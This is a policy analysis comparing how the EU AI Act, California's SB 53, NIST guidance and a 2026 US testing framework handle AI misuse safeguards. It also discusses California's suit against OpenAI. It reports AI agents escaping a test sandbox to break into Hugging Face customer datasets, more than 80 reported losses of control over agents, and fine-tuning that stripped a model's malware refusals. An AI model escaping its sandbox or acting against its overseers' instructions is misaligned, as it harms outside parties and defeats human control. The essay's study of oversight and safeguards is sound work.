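A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can't find or estimate that figure, Freshfields, another law firm, notes that it should use a third of 10²⁵ calculations as the threshold.

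Very little fine-tuning comes close to this. The security firm in the earlier example tuned a model on 20,000 malware reports. If each report had 2,000 tokens and the firm went through them three times, it trained on 120 million tokens. A common estimate of the computing needed is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters, *C* is about 7 × 10²⁰. The fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 4,000 times as much. Yet in that example, the tuning greatly weakened the model's refusals to help with malware.

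The test therefore measures how much work a company did on a model, but it is a poor measure of how that work affected the safeguards. An attack that removes a model's refusals with one training prompt would normally fall far below the threshold.

There are good reasons for a high threshold, though. If every fine-tuned model made its owner a provider, thousands of small firms would have to document and assess models they barely understand. Even above the threshold, the European Commission asks a modifier to document only the changes and the new training data. It says that its guidelines aren't legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment, so a small modification with a large effect might still count. But a company can discover such an effect only by testing the tuned model, and the compute threshold gives it no reason to. A short before-and-after test for any model tuned on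 security data would be a better trigger, and would take far less work than a provider's full duties.

### Publishing a policy and meeting a standard

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, choose mitigations and check that the mitigations are adequate. They must also publish a report with each new model and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

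SB 53 doesn't specify how good a safeguard has to be, so a developer can comply by promising and delivering a weak filter, but can break the law if it promises a strong one and falls short. This gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise little. Publishing policies is still useful because customers and researchers can compare them and notice when one company leaves out something its rivals include.

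The law also covers only very large harms. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For hacking, the model must carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. The novice extortionist in the earlier scenario falls outside the definition on both counts, because each attack causes $1 million in damage and a person directs the model.

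NIST's guidance is closer to a standard for good judgement, but it is voluntary. Under it, developers should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, assess the residual risk of each planned deployment, and change or delay any deployment whose risk they can't manage. They should also compare the model with the tools attackers already have. NIST published the guidance as a second draft in January 2025 and doesn't appear to have finalized it. The guidance covers only deliberate misuse, so it wouldn't have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

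| | Is it binding? | Who decides how strong a safeguard must be? | What happens after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The Act is, and the code is one way to comply | The developer, which must justify its choice to the AI Office | Corrective orders, restricted access or fines |
| SB 53 | Yes | The developer, in its published framework | Civil penalties for breaking the law's rules or the framework |
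| NIST draft | No | The developer | Nothing under the guidance itself |
| US testing framework of June 2026 | Not formally | Unclear | Unclear, though the government has used export controls |

In the first three rows, the developer makes the initial judgement. The EU differs because an official can examine the reasons and reject them.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The last row of the table refers to a presidential executive order from June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create any licensing requirement.

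Some observers doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two best models offline. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare published an analysis of these events titled *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

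I think the arrangement gives the government much of the power of a licensing system over the few companies with the most capable models. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its main product for almost three weeks will think hard before refusing a request. The arrangement still differs from licensing, because no developer needs a permit to release a model, and the export controls came after Fable 5's release, in response to a particular bypass.

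It lacks the published criteria, decision deadlines and appeals that normally protect applicants in a licensing system. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. A developer can't fit its safeguards to a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat a narrow bypass on a hosted model differently from a serious one.

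### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The case may show whether a developer can be liable for inadequate safeguards even when no law specifies which safeguards it needed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on older, more general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances.

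As part of the unfair competition claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A court can decide whether OpenAI misled people by comparing what the company said with what it did, without working out how strong a sandbox should be.

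Bonta's nuisance claim is more ambitious. He argues that OpenAI endangered critical infrastructure, institutions and the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). To accept this, a court would have to decide which safeguards were necessary. Its ruling could become a rough standard for other developers, at least for internal tests. The ruling would be less useful for deciding how strict a public chatbot's filter should be, because no customer was misusing the model.

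Bonta also has to show that the danger affected the public, not only one company. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. That harm is fairly small for a public nuisance, so the claim may depend on the harm that could have happened and on the other incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

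The first part of this reply could help both sides. If every lab has the same problem, it is harder to call OpenAI unusually careless. But a widely known problem is also foreseeable, and Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The later improvements show that OpenAI took the incident seriously, but they don't settle whether it should have made them earlier.

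California wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. The penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. Together, the two entities would owe $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers.

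A victory based only on a deception claim could lead companies to say less about their safeguards, so that fewer of their statements could be proved false. Laws such as SB 53 reduce this problem by requiring large developers to publish certain information.

### Minimum standards and case-by-case judgement

A uniform minimum standard is easier to enforce than a duty to be reasonable because an inspector can run the same test on every model and publish the result. Timm and colleagues propose such a standard, which would require models to resist a set of widely known bypass techniques. Several developers already block these techniques with publicly described defences, so a company that fails the test would have little excuse.

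But a single rule can easily be wrong for some deployments. A requirement to block 99% of requests for exploits would be sensible for a public chatbot but would make an access tier for penetration testers useless. Developers of open-weight models couldn't guarantee that their models would still meet it after release. OpenAI could have met it for every customer and still had the July break-in. Companies may also focus on passing the test, as they do with other benchmarks, and neglect attacks it doesn't cover.

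Case-by-case judgement avoids these problems because the developer can consider the users, the tools and the alternatives. But the developer also wants to sell the model. The developer chooses the scenarios, estimates the uplift and decides what counts as acceptable, and an optimistic guess at any of these steps can justify a weaker safeguard. An outsider who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether the judgement was sound or just suited the developer.

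A middle position is to fix the procedure and let the safeguards vary. Every developer or deployer would have to answer the same questions in writing, test the system as people will use it, and let someone independent check the answers. The results could look very different:

| | Public chatbot | Tier for penetration testers | Internal hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | A novice gets help with an attack | Someone steals an account | An agent attacks an outside system |
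| Main safeguard | Classifier and account bans | Identity checks and login security | Closed network and live monitoring |
| Test of the safeguard | Testers try to get past the filter | Testers try to take over an account | A decoy target outside the sandbox |
| Test of the cost | Share of ordinary coding requests blocked | Share of authorised work blocked | Tasks the agent can't finish offline |
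| Reason to test again | A new bypass or a stronger model | A new kind of user | A new tool or connection |

The EU's code already works much like this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice, and that minimum applies mostly to how a company reaches its decision. But the code covers false positives less directly than risk, so a developer could follow it carefully and still block much defensive work. I would add a question about false positives to the procedure.

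Any procedure can become a formality if a developer writes a long report about a scenario it chose because it was easy, and a busy official checks only that every heading is there. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 for its whole AI Act team, and warned that it needed exceptional technical talent. 高 reports that after the July break-in, Brando Benifei, who had guided the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

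For this reason, I think the procedure should include a few fixed minimums where the same rule makes sense almost everywhere. Anyone who runs an agent with offensive skills should be able to monitor and stop it. Accounts with relaxed filters should have phishing-resistant logins, and developers should report serious break-ins within days. None of these rules requires a regulator to decide how many exploit requests a model should refuse, which depends far more on who is asking and what else they could use.
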